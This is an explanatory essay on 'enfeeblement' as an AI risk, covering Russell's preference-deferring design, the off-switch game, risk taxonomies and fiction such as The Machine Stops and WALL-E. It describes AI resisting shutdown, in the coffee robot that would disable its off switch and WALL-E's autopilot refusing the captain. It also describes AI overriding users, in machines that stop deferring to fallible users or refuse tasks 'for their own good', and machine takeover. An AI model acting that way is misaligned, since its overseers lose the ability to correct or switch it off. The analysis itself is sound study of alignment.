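# Enfeeblement in AI-risk writing and risk taxonomies

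## What enfeeblement means in writing on AI risk

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement means the loss of human skill, knowledge or will through reliance on AI, to the point where people could no longer run or direct their own society. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known account of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping advanced AI under human control. Enfeeblement has since become a regular entry in catalogues of AI risk. For example, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists it with seven other hazards, including weaponization, deception and power-seeking by AI systems. Writers who use the term disagree about what declines in people.

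### A power grid after twenty years

Suppose the control room of a regional electricity grid adopts an AI system that at first only gives advice. This is close to present practice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the body that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that could give operators recommendations in real time. In the imagined control room, the advice is good, the operators accept nearly all of it, and after a few years the AI issues the commands itself while the operators watch. This arrangement works for twenty years. In that time, the people who once balanced supply and demand by hand retire, and their replacements have only ever supervised the AI.

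The veterans have lost practised skill, even though the lights have stayed on throughout. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control that writers on AI still cite, explained how this happens. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few moves and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. He will also take over at a bad time, because people switch to manual control when something unusual has already happened.

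Their replacements never had the skill, so what is lost is the knowledge one generation would have passed to the next. Bainbridge expected this in the plants of her own day, which she described as "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. She thought manuals and lectures would not fill the gap, because people who study a process in a classroom without practising on it understand little and remember less. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in the labour market, where the route to becoming an expert may disappear if firms automate the junior jobs in which people used to spend years mastering a task. An operator whose skills have faded can retrain under a colleague who still has them, but once no such colleague remains, operators have only the documents and the machine to learn from.

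Real grids have a partial safeguard. *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, a North American rule, requires the coordinators who oversee regional grids to train their operators every year in restoring the system. Yearly drills can preserve a rarely used skill, but someone has to design them and assess the trainees. By year twenty in the imagined control room, the AI may be the only one competent to assess them.

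People can govern themselves without knowing how to operate the systems they depend on. Most citizens never knew how to balance a grid, but they governed it through regulators, engineers who could testify, reporters and elections. They decided which districts lose power first in a shortage and how much to pay for spare capacity. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens hand over lawmaking but still rule themselves as long as they can understand, criticize and replace their representatives. The paper sets a modest standard for AI, which is that some people should be able to build the systems, others should be able to interpret them, the people affected should be able to challenge them, and institutions should be able to revise them. The region on the imagined grid falls below that standard when nobody can tell the regulator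 whether the AI's rationing plan is good. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same condition on a smaller scale, where a person can delegate a task but can no longer judge the result.

People might keep all of this and still lose the will to take part. The grid company could offer courses in manual control that nobody takes, and the regulator could hold hearings that nobody attends. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview about his book, Russell described a future in which humanity has lost its purpose as a disaster in its own right, alongside nuclear war and climate change. He told another interviewer, Maciej Chojnowski, that people might come to learn for the sake of a richer inner life, but that he did not think this the most likely outcome. Bainbridge gives a contrary anecdote about an automated plant where managers had to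 be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators wanted to do the work even though they didn't have to. They had presumably learned it by hand, so the anecdote doesn't show what people who had never run anything would want, but it is some reason to doubt that people automatically lose the will to take part when they lose the skill.

No one chooses this outcome at any point in the twenty years, and the operator is right each time he accepts good advice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes enfeeblement as an erosion of human capabilities and agency that results from countless small decisions to delegate, each rational for the person who makes it.

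### The terms the argument needs

Deskilling is the decline of a particular skill in people who stop practising it, or the failure to acquire it at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) covers both, describing how existing skills atrophy and how some users may never develop the foundations of expertise. In the grid example, the veterans' skills decline and their replacements never acquire them. Deskilling is much narrower than enfeeblement and often harmless. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), delegation can count as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the displaced skill matters only in a few situations. The grid fits that test poorly because operators hardly ever need manual control, but when they do, a whole region's power depends on them.

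How far AI causes lasting deskilling is unsettled. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats deskilling as well documented in earlier technological revolutions and likens skills to muscles. That comparison fits experienced workers better than their replacements, who never developed the skills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious about today's conversational systems, saying that whether less practice leads to durable loss, and for whom, "remains an open empirical question".

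Overreliance means trusting an AI system to do more than it can. An operator over-relies on the grid AI if he accepts its forecast of demand during an ice storm unlike anything in its training data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this over-trust from deskilling, the atrophy of skill. If engineers make the system as good as its operators think it is, they eliminate overreliance, but deskilling continues, perhaps faster.

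Leverage is the influence people have because institutions need their labour, consent or attention. Grid operators who run the system by hand can walk out, so the company and the government have to listen to them. Operators who only watch the system have far less to withhold, however skilled they are. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the same loss for humanity as a whole. If autonomous corporations could sustain and expand an economy without any people in it, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them. They class this scenario as economic displacement rather than enfeeblement, which seems right because people can lose leverage while keeping their skills.

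An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this wider definition, counting any risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Critch and Krueger count only extinction and expressly exclude futures in which people survive without flourishing. A collapse of the imagined grid, even one that killed many people, would not be existential under either definition. If people lost control of every system they depend on, as they did with the grid, and could never regain control of any of them, the wider definition could cover that outcome, but the narrower one would apply only if people also died out.

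Alignment, finally, means that an AI system tries to do what the people it serves want. The word "want" hides a good deal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates six things an AI might be aligned with, and four of them matter most for enfeeblement:

- *Instructions.* The AI does what the operators tell it to do. If they tell the grid AI to keep outages to a minimum, it has good reason to keep trainees away from the controls, because trainees make mistakes.
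- *Present preferences.* The AI goes by what people's behaviour shows they prefer, which Gabriel calls revealed preferences. What the operators do, year after year, is press "accept".
- *Considered preferences.* The AI does what people would want if they were rational and informed. Operators who understood where the twenty years were leading might ask for the short spell of hands-on control in each shift that Bainbridge once suggested.
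- *Wellbeing.* The AI does what is good for people. Most accounts of a good life include autonomy, as Gabriel notes, so this AI might hand over the controls whether or not the operators felt like taking them.

An AI can therefore be aligned in one sense but not in another, as with the grid AI that learns from the "accept" button. The problem gets harder over time because the operators' preferences adapt. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. Similarly, operators who have only ever supervised may sincerely want nothing more, and an AI that satisfies this preference prolongs the dependence that produced it. An AI that follows their considered preferences offers better protection, but no guarantee. Gabriel recalls David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal,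 so a well-informed operator who reasons soundly could still choose to be dependent.

### How the main texts define enfeeblement

Most of the definitions in use come from three texts. In a fourth, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), Rousse tries to correct Russell's definition.

| Text | What people lose | How they lose it | What makes it bad |
|---|---|---|---|
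| *Human Compatible* | The chain of learning that re-creates civilization in each new generation | Machines hold the knowledge, so the practical reason to learn it disappears | The human race loses its autonomy, and the process is very hard to reverse |
| Critch and Krueger | Physical or mental strength | AI systems assist people or interfere with them | Weakened people and institutions mismanage dangerous technologies |
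| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Know-how, and with it the ability to self-govern | People delegate more and more important functions to machines | Humanity depends completely on machines |
| Rousse | The capacity to care about things | AI removes the occasions on which people practise caring | People disengage, until nothing really matters to them |

Critch and Krueger's definition is the broadest of the four because only theirs includes bodily weakness. Their account of the danger is also the most indirect. They call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of human society as it exists, but they treat it mainly as a social condition that makes other catastrophes more likely, because people with impaired judgement inherit hazardous technologies and handle them badly. To detect any general decline, they want societies to track abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory.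 These measures would miss much of what worries Russell, since a population could score well on all of them even if nobody in it could restart a failed power grid.

Russell worries that people will stop passing on their knowledge. In his example, passengers on a cruise ship run by machines might be healthy and clever but still unable to take the wheel, because nobody had a reason to teach them. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the erosion of know-how as a cause and focus on its political result, which is that humanity can no longer govern itself. In an appendix, they add a second route, in which organizations cede control to AI to keep up with one another and people become economically irrelevant. People then lose their leverage before their skills, which decline because few have an incentive to learn anything.

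Rousse thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. He would call people enfeebled if they remembered how everything worked but had stopped caring about any of it, though they would not count as enfeebled under a definition based on knowledge. He breaks caring down into skills that people have to practise, such as putting a vague concern into words or committing themselves without a guarantee of success. On this account, losing the will to take part is more like ordinary deskilling than it first appears. His paper is a philosophical argument, however, and includes no measurements of whether the capacity to care erodes.

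The definitions classify the imagined grid differently. Under Russell's, it becomes a small case of enfeeblement when the last manual operator retires without having trained a successor, because that breaks the chain of teaching. Under Critch and Krueger's, it counts only if the operators or the public have become weaker in body or mind, which twenty years of uneventful supervision may or may not have caused. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's, the answer depends on how many other important functions people can no longer perform, since a society that has lost one skill can still govern itself.

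Russell, Critch and Krueger, and Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that AI systems can enfeeble people even when they work properly and obey their users. The main question about enfeeblement is whether this is true, and the answer may depend on which of the four senses of alignment the systems satisfy.

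## Machine dependence in fiction from Butler to WALL-E

The idea that machines could enfeeble people while working perfectly is older than the computer. Victorian and Edwardian writers imagined three ways this might happen: people might lose their bargaining position once machines could run without their labour, lose the hardships that had kept them capable, or forget how to repair the machines that kept them alive. Researchers writing about AI risk still mention these stories, usually in a line or two and not always accurately.

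### Servitude in exchange for comfort

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist. The letter is partly a joke (Butler considers the prospects for courtship between steam engines), but he also argues that machines improve much faster than animals and plants, and that people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, which will serve machines as intellect has served humans. He concludes that machines will eventually be the superior race, and that people will be to them what horses and dogs are now to people.

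Butler thinks people will be comfortable in this position, probably more so than in their "present wild state". He reasons that people treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines will depend on people to feed them, mend them and help build their offspring. This dependence gives people some leverage, but it is their only protection. Butler notes that machines already help to make other machines, though he thinks it will be a very long time before they can reproduce by themselves. He doesn't ask what would happen to people's comfort after that, when, by his own reasoning, the machines would no longer have a reason to be kind.

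Butler's remedy is to destroy every machine at once. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he answers that the objection proves people are already slaves. But being unable to live without machines only shows that people depend on them, and it takes a further argument to show that they have lost control of their lives. People in 1863 couldn't have given up farming either, and few would say that farming had enslaved them. Modern accounts of enfeeblement also need an argument that gets from dependence to loss of control.

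Butler's letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about a country that has abolished most of its machinery. In the novel, a professor's treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy all machines that came into use in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they reach by haggling. Going beyond the letter, the professor expects bondage to machines to arrive so gradually, and with so many conveniences, that people and machines will never openly fight. He also reckons that people who lost every tool, and the knowledge of how to make more, would die out in about six weeks, which may be why the Erewhonians keep their older machines.

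Butler also presented the opposing view. In his preface to a later edition, he recalls that a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view," also went into the book. In the book, an opponent of the professor argues that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens a man's arm, and it would be odd to call him the servant of his arm. This is a good reply for tools that people direct, but it is weaker for machines that decide for themselves what to do.

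### Strength without a use

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), people decline because they are safe. The Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, a small, gentle people who tire easily and quickly lose interest in him. He sees no disease, weeds or work. On his first evening he concludes that civilization's success has weakened them, since "security sets a premium on feebleness".

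He argues that hardship favours people who are strong, active and quick-witted. Civilization gradually removes that hardship through medicine, agriculture and the end of war, until weak people do as well as strong ones. The weak then do better, because the strong are "fretted by an energy for which there was no outlet". That energy goes into art for a while, and then even the art fades. The theory needs this restlessness because safety alone only stops rewarding strength, and for strength to decline in the way he describes, it must also become a burden.

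The Time Traveller gives up part of this theory when he finds the Morlocks, a pale people who live underground among machines. He guesses that the Eloi descend from property owners and the Morlocks from their workers. Later he realizes that the Morlocks still clothe the Eloi but also eat them, so the former masters have become livestock. Butler had also compared people to livestock, but to illustrate comfortable servitude rather than slaughter. The Time Traveller admits that his final explanation may be wrong.

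His explanation of why the Morlocks came out on top comes closest to present concerns. He supposes that they kept more initiative than the Eloi because they worked with machinery, which "still needs some little thought outside habit". Bainbridge made a similar observation about industrial plants, where people keep their skills only as long as they use them. In Wells, though, some humans always maintain the machines. Russell fears an enfeeblement in which machines would do the maintenance as well, leaving no humans in the Morlocks' role.

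The decline Wells describes is biological and takes hundreds of thousands of years, so it lends little support to a worry about the next few generations. But the Eloi have also lost knowledge that people learn from one another. They no longer know how to make fire, and Weena, the Eloi woman who befriends the Time Traveller, has no idea that writing exists. A society could lose such knowledge within a lifetime or two if everyone stopped teaching it. Wells mentions these details only in passing, but they bear more directly on Russell's worry about teaching than the evolutionary decline does.

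### A machine that nobody can mend

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in an identical room with buttons for food, baths, music and conversation. The Machine that supplies all this works well for most of the story, and most people are content. Vashti, who gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music, kisses her copy of the Machine's instruction manual. Her son Kuno objects, telling her that people built the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now".

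Forster describes the small stages of dependence well. A man boarding an air-ship drops his manual in a gangway where the floor doesn't rise to return it. Instead of picking it up, he feels his arm muscles to find out how they have failed him. The air-ship's attendant, whose unusual duties include speaking to passengers directly, has kept "a certain roughness and originality of manner". Like the Morlocks, she works and has stayed more capable than the people she serves. Later the authorities abolish respirators, without which people from the underground cities can't survive for long on the surface. A few lecturers complain, but almost everyone else accepts the change, and people lose their means of leaving just before they need it.

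Then the Machine starts to go wrong. Vashti reports a fault in her music to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises only to forward her complaint in its turn. People get used to the bad music and the smelly bathwater. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) connects this with their older habit of accepting whatever is "good enough". By this time nobody understands the whole Machine, since each person who tends it knows only a part. When the repair system itself breaks down, nobody can mend it, and the underground civilization dies. Only people living on the surface are left to rebuild.

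People in the story stop noticing faults before they find out that they can't fix them. An engineer could have retired the Machine in time if enough users had still known how music should sound. The story therefore illustrates the loss of judgement better than the loss of any one skill. For the same reason, a society that relies on automatic repair would still want people who can tell when the repairs have failed.

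Weakness in Forster comes from government policy as well as disuse. The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong, and they refuse Kuno permission to become a father. Kuno still recovers a good deal through practice. He walks up and down a railway platform until he regains his sense of distance, exercises until he can hang by his hands, and eventually climbs out to the surface. In this story, one determined person can undo some of the damage, but a tyrannical government stops his example from spreading. Anyone arguing today that enfeeblement is hard to reverse can't rely on such a government and has to identify another obstacle.

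### The ship that comes home

*WALL-E*, Pixar's 2008 animated film, mainly uses Wells's mechanism, but the decline happens faster. Humanity has left a polluted Earth, and after seven hundred years the passengers of the starliner *Axiom* have grown too heavy and weak to walk easily. They ride in floating chairs, facing screens, while robots bring their drinks. They don't walk or learn anything because they don't need to. Forster's mechanism plays little part, because the robots keep the ship in good repair.

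The dispute between the captain and the autopilot illustrates the loss of a bargaining position. When the captain wants to take the ship back to Earth, the autopilot refuses because it is still following a secret order that the head of the company gave centuries earlier. It is aligned with a dead man's instructions and gives no weight to what the people on board want now. The captain has had so little to do that he doesn't discover how little authority he has until he first tries to use it.

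The film ends differently from Forster's story, in which people lose the Machine because it breaks. The captain of the *Axiom* becomes curious about Earth and questions the ship's computer about it until late at night. He struggles to his feet, switches off the autopilot and brings the ship home. The passengers leave a comfortable life that could have continued, but they keep their machines and begin to farm with the robots' help.

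This ending depends on some luck. The computer still holds the knowledge and explains it on request, the autopilot has a switch that a person can reach, and the captain is still curious after seven centuries of human idleness. His curiosity is the hardest of these to believe if one shares Rousse's view that people have to practise caring about things. The film assumes it, as Forster assumes that the Machine will fail.

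### Where researchers cite the stories

Alan Turing brought Butler into the discussion of computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Butler's machines rise because people feed them, mend them and breed better ones, but Turing reasoned that machines would soon outstrip human intelligence, would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He also expected intellectuals to have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines' thinking, which is close to the opposite of enfeeblement. His reference to Butler therefore belongs to the history of worries about machine takeover.

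Russell uses *Erewhon* in much the same way in *Human Compatible*, to illustrate the loss of control over machines more intelligent than people. For enfeeblement he turns to the later stories. He told 80,000 Hours that "The Machine Stops" was "a pretty good exploration" of the problem, and joked that Forster had invented the massive open online course in 1909. He focuses on how people in the story have no useful work and fill their time with lectures. This fairly describes Vashti's life while the Machine is running well, but his point does not involve the breakdown that gives the story its title.

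Russell told Chojnowski that his endless cruise was "exactly as envisaged in the film Wall-E". The comparison fits the seven hundred years before the film begins, but the film is about how the cruise ends. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Mazeika mention only *WALL-E*, as a picture of humanity completely dependent on machines. Like Russell, they leave out the passengers' return to Earth.

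Leaving out the ending of WALL-E does no harm if the film is only an illustration, but it would matter a good deal if anyone offered the film as evidence, because the captain's actions count against the idea that enfeeblement is very hard to reverse.

### What a story can support

A story can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely, because the author chooses every step. Forster makes it easy to see how people could lose a vital skill without anyone deciding to give it up. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which 80,000 Hours lists among the works that came up in its interview with Russell, describe a different outcome. Machines far cleverer than people run nearly everything, yet the human citizens remain lively, curious and fond of difficult hobbies.

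Critch and Krueger warn in *ARCHES* that an association with science fiction can weaken discussion of AI risk. Enfeeblement seems especially vulnerable to this because the example most people know is *WALL-E*, a children's cartoon. Someone who finds the cartoon silly may also dismiss the argument about teaching and incentives, which doesn't depend on the film.

The mechanisms can be considered apart from the stories, but each then needs its own evidence. Economists can study whether people lose influence when firms stop needing their labour. Psychologists can measure whether skills fade when people stop using them, and engineers can test whether a control room could run its plant by hand. If the findings were reassuring, the similar fears of Butler, Wells and Forster would count for very little. The writers' agreement isn't independent evidence either, because later writers often know the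 earlier books.

Stories are more useful for finding out what people value. Forster's first two parts work somewhat like a thought experiment. They describe a life of safe and contented dependence and leave the reader to decide whether it is a bad one. Most readers probably decide that it is, but they may be reacting less to the dependence than to other things in the story. Forster describes Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh", and her society kills babies, separates parents from children and puts dissenters out on the surface to die. A fairer test would be a Machine that never breaks, in a world with no killing or tyranny, where Vashti's friends visit her in person and she gives her lectures happily until she dies of old age. Some readers would envy her, and others would still think she had missed something important.

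## The problem Stuart Russell leaves open for machines that defer to us

Russell raises enfeeblement on the last pages of *Human Compatible*, after describing a machine he thinks people could safely live with. Such a machine might be far more intelligent than its users, but it would ask before doing anything they might not like and let them switch it off. The design depends on users being able to tell whether a proposal is good for them, and enfeebled people may have lost that ability.

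### Three principles

Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, such as winning a game or getting people to click on things, and the system pursues it. Russell calls this the standard model. He thinks it becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, because nobody can write down everything people care about. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee also has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee if someone turns it off.

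Russell would replace the standard model with what amounts to a preference-deferring AI, built on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. The machine's ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything you might care about, including how much of your life you run yourself. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead. The life you would choose is the one you prefer. The machine builds a separate model of each person's preferences and tries to satisfy them all, rather than adopting one ideal set of values for everybody.

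The machine also looks for the preferences behind people's behaviour. Russell's example is an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A machine that watched him would learn that he badly wants his children to do well, and it would look for honest ways to help. To make inferences like this, the machine has to allow for the mistakes and weaknesses that lead people to act against their preferences. In Gabriel's terms, Russell is aiming at something like considered preferences, but his evidence comes from behaviour, which mostly reveals present preferences.

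### Why an uncertain machine waits

Russell explains deference with a robot assistant, Robbie, and its user, Harriet. Robbie could book Harriet into an expensive hotel but doesn't know how much she would like it. As far as Robbie can tell, the booking might be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. The average is +10 and not booking is worth 0, so if Robbie had only these two options, it would book the hotel despite a 40 per cent chance of making Harriet unhappy.

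Robbie can also tell Harriet the plan and wait. If she would dislike the hotel, she stops the booking and the result is worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. The difference of 8 comes entirely from the bad bookings that Harriet prevents. Since Robbie's only objective is to satisfy her preferences, it has a reason to leave her able to say no.

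The example is a simple case of a result that Russell had already published with three colleagues. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The paper proves that if the human always allows actions that benefit her and always stops those that don't, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would benefit her. It compares this with a theorem in decision theory that free information can't make a decision worse on average. When Harriet allows or stops the booking, she gives Robbie information about what she wants.

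Harriet's choice about whether to switch Robbie off is informative only because it depends on whether the booking is good for her. If the off switch worked at random, Robbie would have no reason to protect it. A robot that is certain what she wants also gains nothing by waiting for her decision. Russell accepts that a machine could eventually learn so much about Harriet that it stopped deferring to her. He considers this harmless as long as the machine is right, because it would then always do what she would have done in its place.

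### When the user judges badly

These results assume that Harriet judges well. Suppose instead that she decides wrongly with probability *e*, stopping some good bookings and allowing some bad ones. Neither the book nor the paper works out this case with Russell's numbers, so the calculations here extend his example.

Good bookings now contribute 18 × (1 − *e*), because Harriet blocks some of them by mistake. The bad bookings she lets through subtract 8 × *e*, since 40 per cent of possible bookings are bad and they are worth −20 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 18 − 26*e*. Booking at once is still worth 10, so it becomes the better option when *e* rises above 8/26, or about 0.31. If *e* reaches 0.5, Harriet's decisions are no better than chance, and waiting is worth only 5.

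The limit on how often the user can be wrong, almost a third of the time in this example, falls as the machine learns more about her. Suppose Robbie watches Harriet for longer and narrows the range to between −10 and +30. The average is still 10, but now only a quarter of possible bookings are bad, and none is very bad. Waiting is worth 11.25 − 12.5*e*, so it is better only if Harriet is wrong less than a tenth of the time.

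| How often Harriet is wrong | Value of waiting, range −40 to +60 | Value of waiting, range −10 to +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 11.25 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 8.75 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |

In both columns, booking at once is worth 10. Enfeeblement would increase the error rate while experience made the machine more certain, and both changes make waiting less attractive. In the imagined grid control room, for example, the AI has twenty years of decisions to learn from, and the operators have had no practice in that time.

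Many of those operators, however, would simply press "accept" every time rather than make random mistakes. If Harriet approves everything, she never blocks a good booking, but she lets every bad one through, and waiting is worth 18 − 8 = 10. Robbie gets the same 10 by booking at once, so asking her makes no difference. Russell suggests that a realistic model should include a penalty for interrupting Harriet, because her time is valuable. Even a tiny penalty would lead Robbie to stop asking her if she always says yes.

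Robbie can book without asking and still be acting in Harriet's interest. If she is wrong often enough, she does better on average that way. She also loses control of the decision, but in this model that loss counts only if she has a preference about it and Robbie has included that preference in the value of the booking.

### What the authors say about incompetent users

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that whether a machine should defer to a person depends on that person's competence. They think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. Similarly, enfeebled people could still be good judges of what a machine proposes if they had only become physically weak, which Critch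 and Krueger's definition allows, but not if they had lost the relevant knowledge.

In the book, the passenger is a naughty two-year-old on a freeway, and Russell reasonably thinks the car is right to ignore her. But she will grow up and learn to drive, or at least to recognize a dangerous road, while enfeebled adults would not learn these things if nobody was teaching them.

The paper also gives a formula for the advantage of waiting when the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve:

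Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here Δ is how much better it is for the robot to wait for the human than to take the best alternative. The robot's belief about the action's value has mean μ and variance σ², so σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's real value, averaged over the possibilities, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] is high for a competent human, because she becomes more likely to approve as an action gets better. As her judgement declines, her approval depends less on the action's real value, and the first term shrinks. The first term also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Once the second term is larger than the first, the robot does better to take the best alternative than to wait for her.

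The paper's model of human error assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. This makes a fallible user less of a problem than in the calculation above, where Harriet is equally likely to misjudge a trivial booking and a terrible one. But an enfeebled user might err mostly when the stakes are high. The grid operators could judge routine proposals well, having seen thousands of them, and have no idea what to do about a collapse that happens once in twenty years.

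Designers might try to compensate by keeping the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it keeps asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is too uncertain does less for its users, and that the loss is greater when it has many possible actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a machine that is too certain has less incentive to let an irrational user switch it off and one that is too uncertain is inefficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not enough, however, because people also have to be competent enough for their answers to be useful.

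Another limitation of these models that matters for enfeeblement is that the robot and the human meet only once in the original game, so the robot has no reason to let her practise making decisions. Over many meetings, a robot might do better by waiting for a user to decide, even one who is wrong 40 per cent of the time, if the practice would improve her judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to future work, and the 2025 paper also names a repeated game as a next step.

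### A trillion years of learning

Russell begins his argument about enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* by estimating that the more than one hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. This was necessary because, until now, civilization could continue only if each new generation learned what earlier ones knew. Written records help, but only if someone reads and understands them.

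Unlike books, machines can act on the knowledge they contain. If they could run civilization by themselves, people would no longer have a practical reason to spend years learning how. Russell expects that most people would then stop learning, and that it would be very hard to start again. The trillion years of learning would, "in a real sense, be lost," even if the machines still held all of it.

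The trillion conveys scale, and the argument would be no stronger or weaker with a figure a tenth of the size. Russell has good grounds for saying that machines could remove a need that books never removed. It is less clear that people learn mainly because they have to, or that the decline would be hard to reverse. A working machine could presumably teach people the knowledge it stores, as the ship's computer does in *WALL-E*.

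Russell does, however, suggest an obstacle to reversal. He calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, because one person gains little from years of hard study if machines already have the knowledge, but if everybody reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. The same reasoning would apply after people had lost the knowledge, because whoever started relearning it first would put in the effort and still be less useful than a machine. If the machines broke down, people would have a reason to learn again, but they might also have lost their only teachers. This is a good reason to think that enfeeblement wouldn't correct itself, though a society that understood the problem might still be able to correct it.

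Russell anticipates the objection that enfeeblement would be the result of bad design, since a machine that served human preferences would never let it happen. He agrees up to a point, because such machines may well understand that people value autonomy and competence, and may insist that people stay responsible for their own lives. The "machines will say no," but he worries that short-sighted and lazy people will not accept this answer.

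Russell compares the situation to bringing up a child, who at some stage realises that her parent could easily tie her shoelaces but is choosing not to. He asks whether superior machines will treat humanity like this for ever, and answers "I suspect not," partly because children can't switch their parents off, whereas people who own a preference-deferring AI can switch it off. If the AI refuses a task for its owners' own good and they insist, it has to decide how seriously to take them. If it treats their insistence as good evidence of what they prefer, it gives in and they go on losing the skill. If it dismisses their insistence as laziness, it treats them as poor judges of their own interests, and by the logic of the off-switch game it then has less reason to defer to them about other things too.

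Russell looks for a cultural solution here rather than a technical one. He thinks people will need to value ability and independence more than they do now, and that they may need the machines' help to make that change.

### Would people stay curious?

Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put a more hopeful view to Russell in 2020. He doubted that people would go on supervising AI, and expected an almost complete handover within a couple of generations because the practical benefits would be so large. But he thought people might still learn about the world, since many already study things that are no use in their jobs, and AI could make education so entertaining that they would want to keep up.

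Russell replied that how curious people are depends on the society they grow up in. He mentioned children raised by wolves, who learn to survive but don't speak, write poetry or try to learn about physics. He said scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture. That culture rewards learning with grades, praise and Nobel prizes, and he thinks it does so mostly because societies have needed competent people. When societies no longer need competent people, he expects the rewards and the curiosity to "decay very rapidly" unless somebody acts to prevent it.

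Wiblin then suggested that people might stop going to school, throw parties and do whatever they found most fulfilling, with AI to help them. Russell answered that people are "extremely plastic" and that what they find fulfilling also depends on their culture. His examples were the Incas, who he had heard used to drag thorny ropes across their tongues, and Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which clones brought up to supply organs accept that this is what they are for.

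These examples are weaker evidence than Russell needs. Children raised by wolves have had no human upbringing, whereas children in an automated society would have parents, books and patient teachers. Their case is evidence that curiosity needs some culture, but not that it needs one in which knowledge is useful. The clones are fictional. If people can adapt to almost anything, they could presumably adapt to a culture that admires learning for its own sake, a possibility Russell granted in his interview with Chojnowski.

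People who learn for pleasure choose what they enjoy, which leaves a gap in Wiblin's optimism. A society could be full of enthusiastic historians and astronomers but have no one who understands its power grid. People need particular knowledge to direct the machines, and some of it is dull. Wiblin did say that AI could make the necessary subjects entertaining, but someone would still have to decide which subjects were necessary and notice if people had stopped learning them.

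In the same interview, Russell answered this problem with his first principle. Human beings "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled," he said, so a machine that satisfies their preferences already has a reason not to enfeeble them. A properly designed machine would help people only as far as it could without taking away their autonomy, and it would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces, as a parent might with a child. Russell is much more comfortable with the comparison to parents here than in the book, where he doubts that it describes the future.

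This answer is hard to reconcile with what Russell told Wiblin about human plasticity. If people can adapt to almost any way of life, the preference that was supposed to protect them could fade, as it might among the grid operators. A machine that learns from behaviour would be slow to detect the change.

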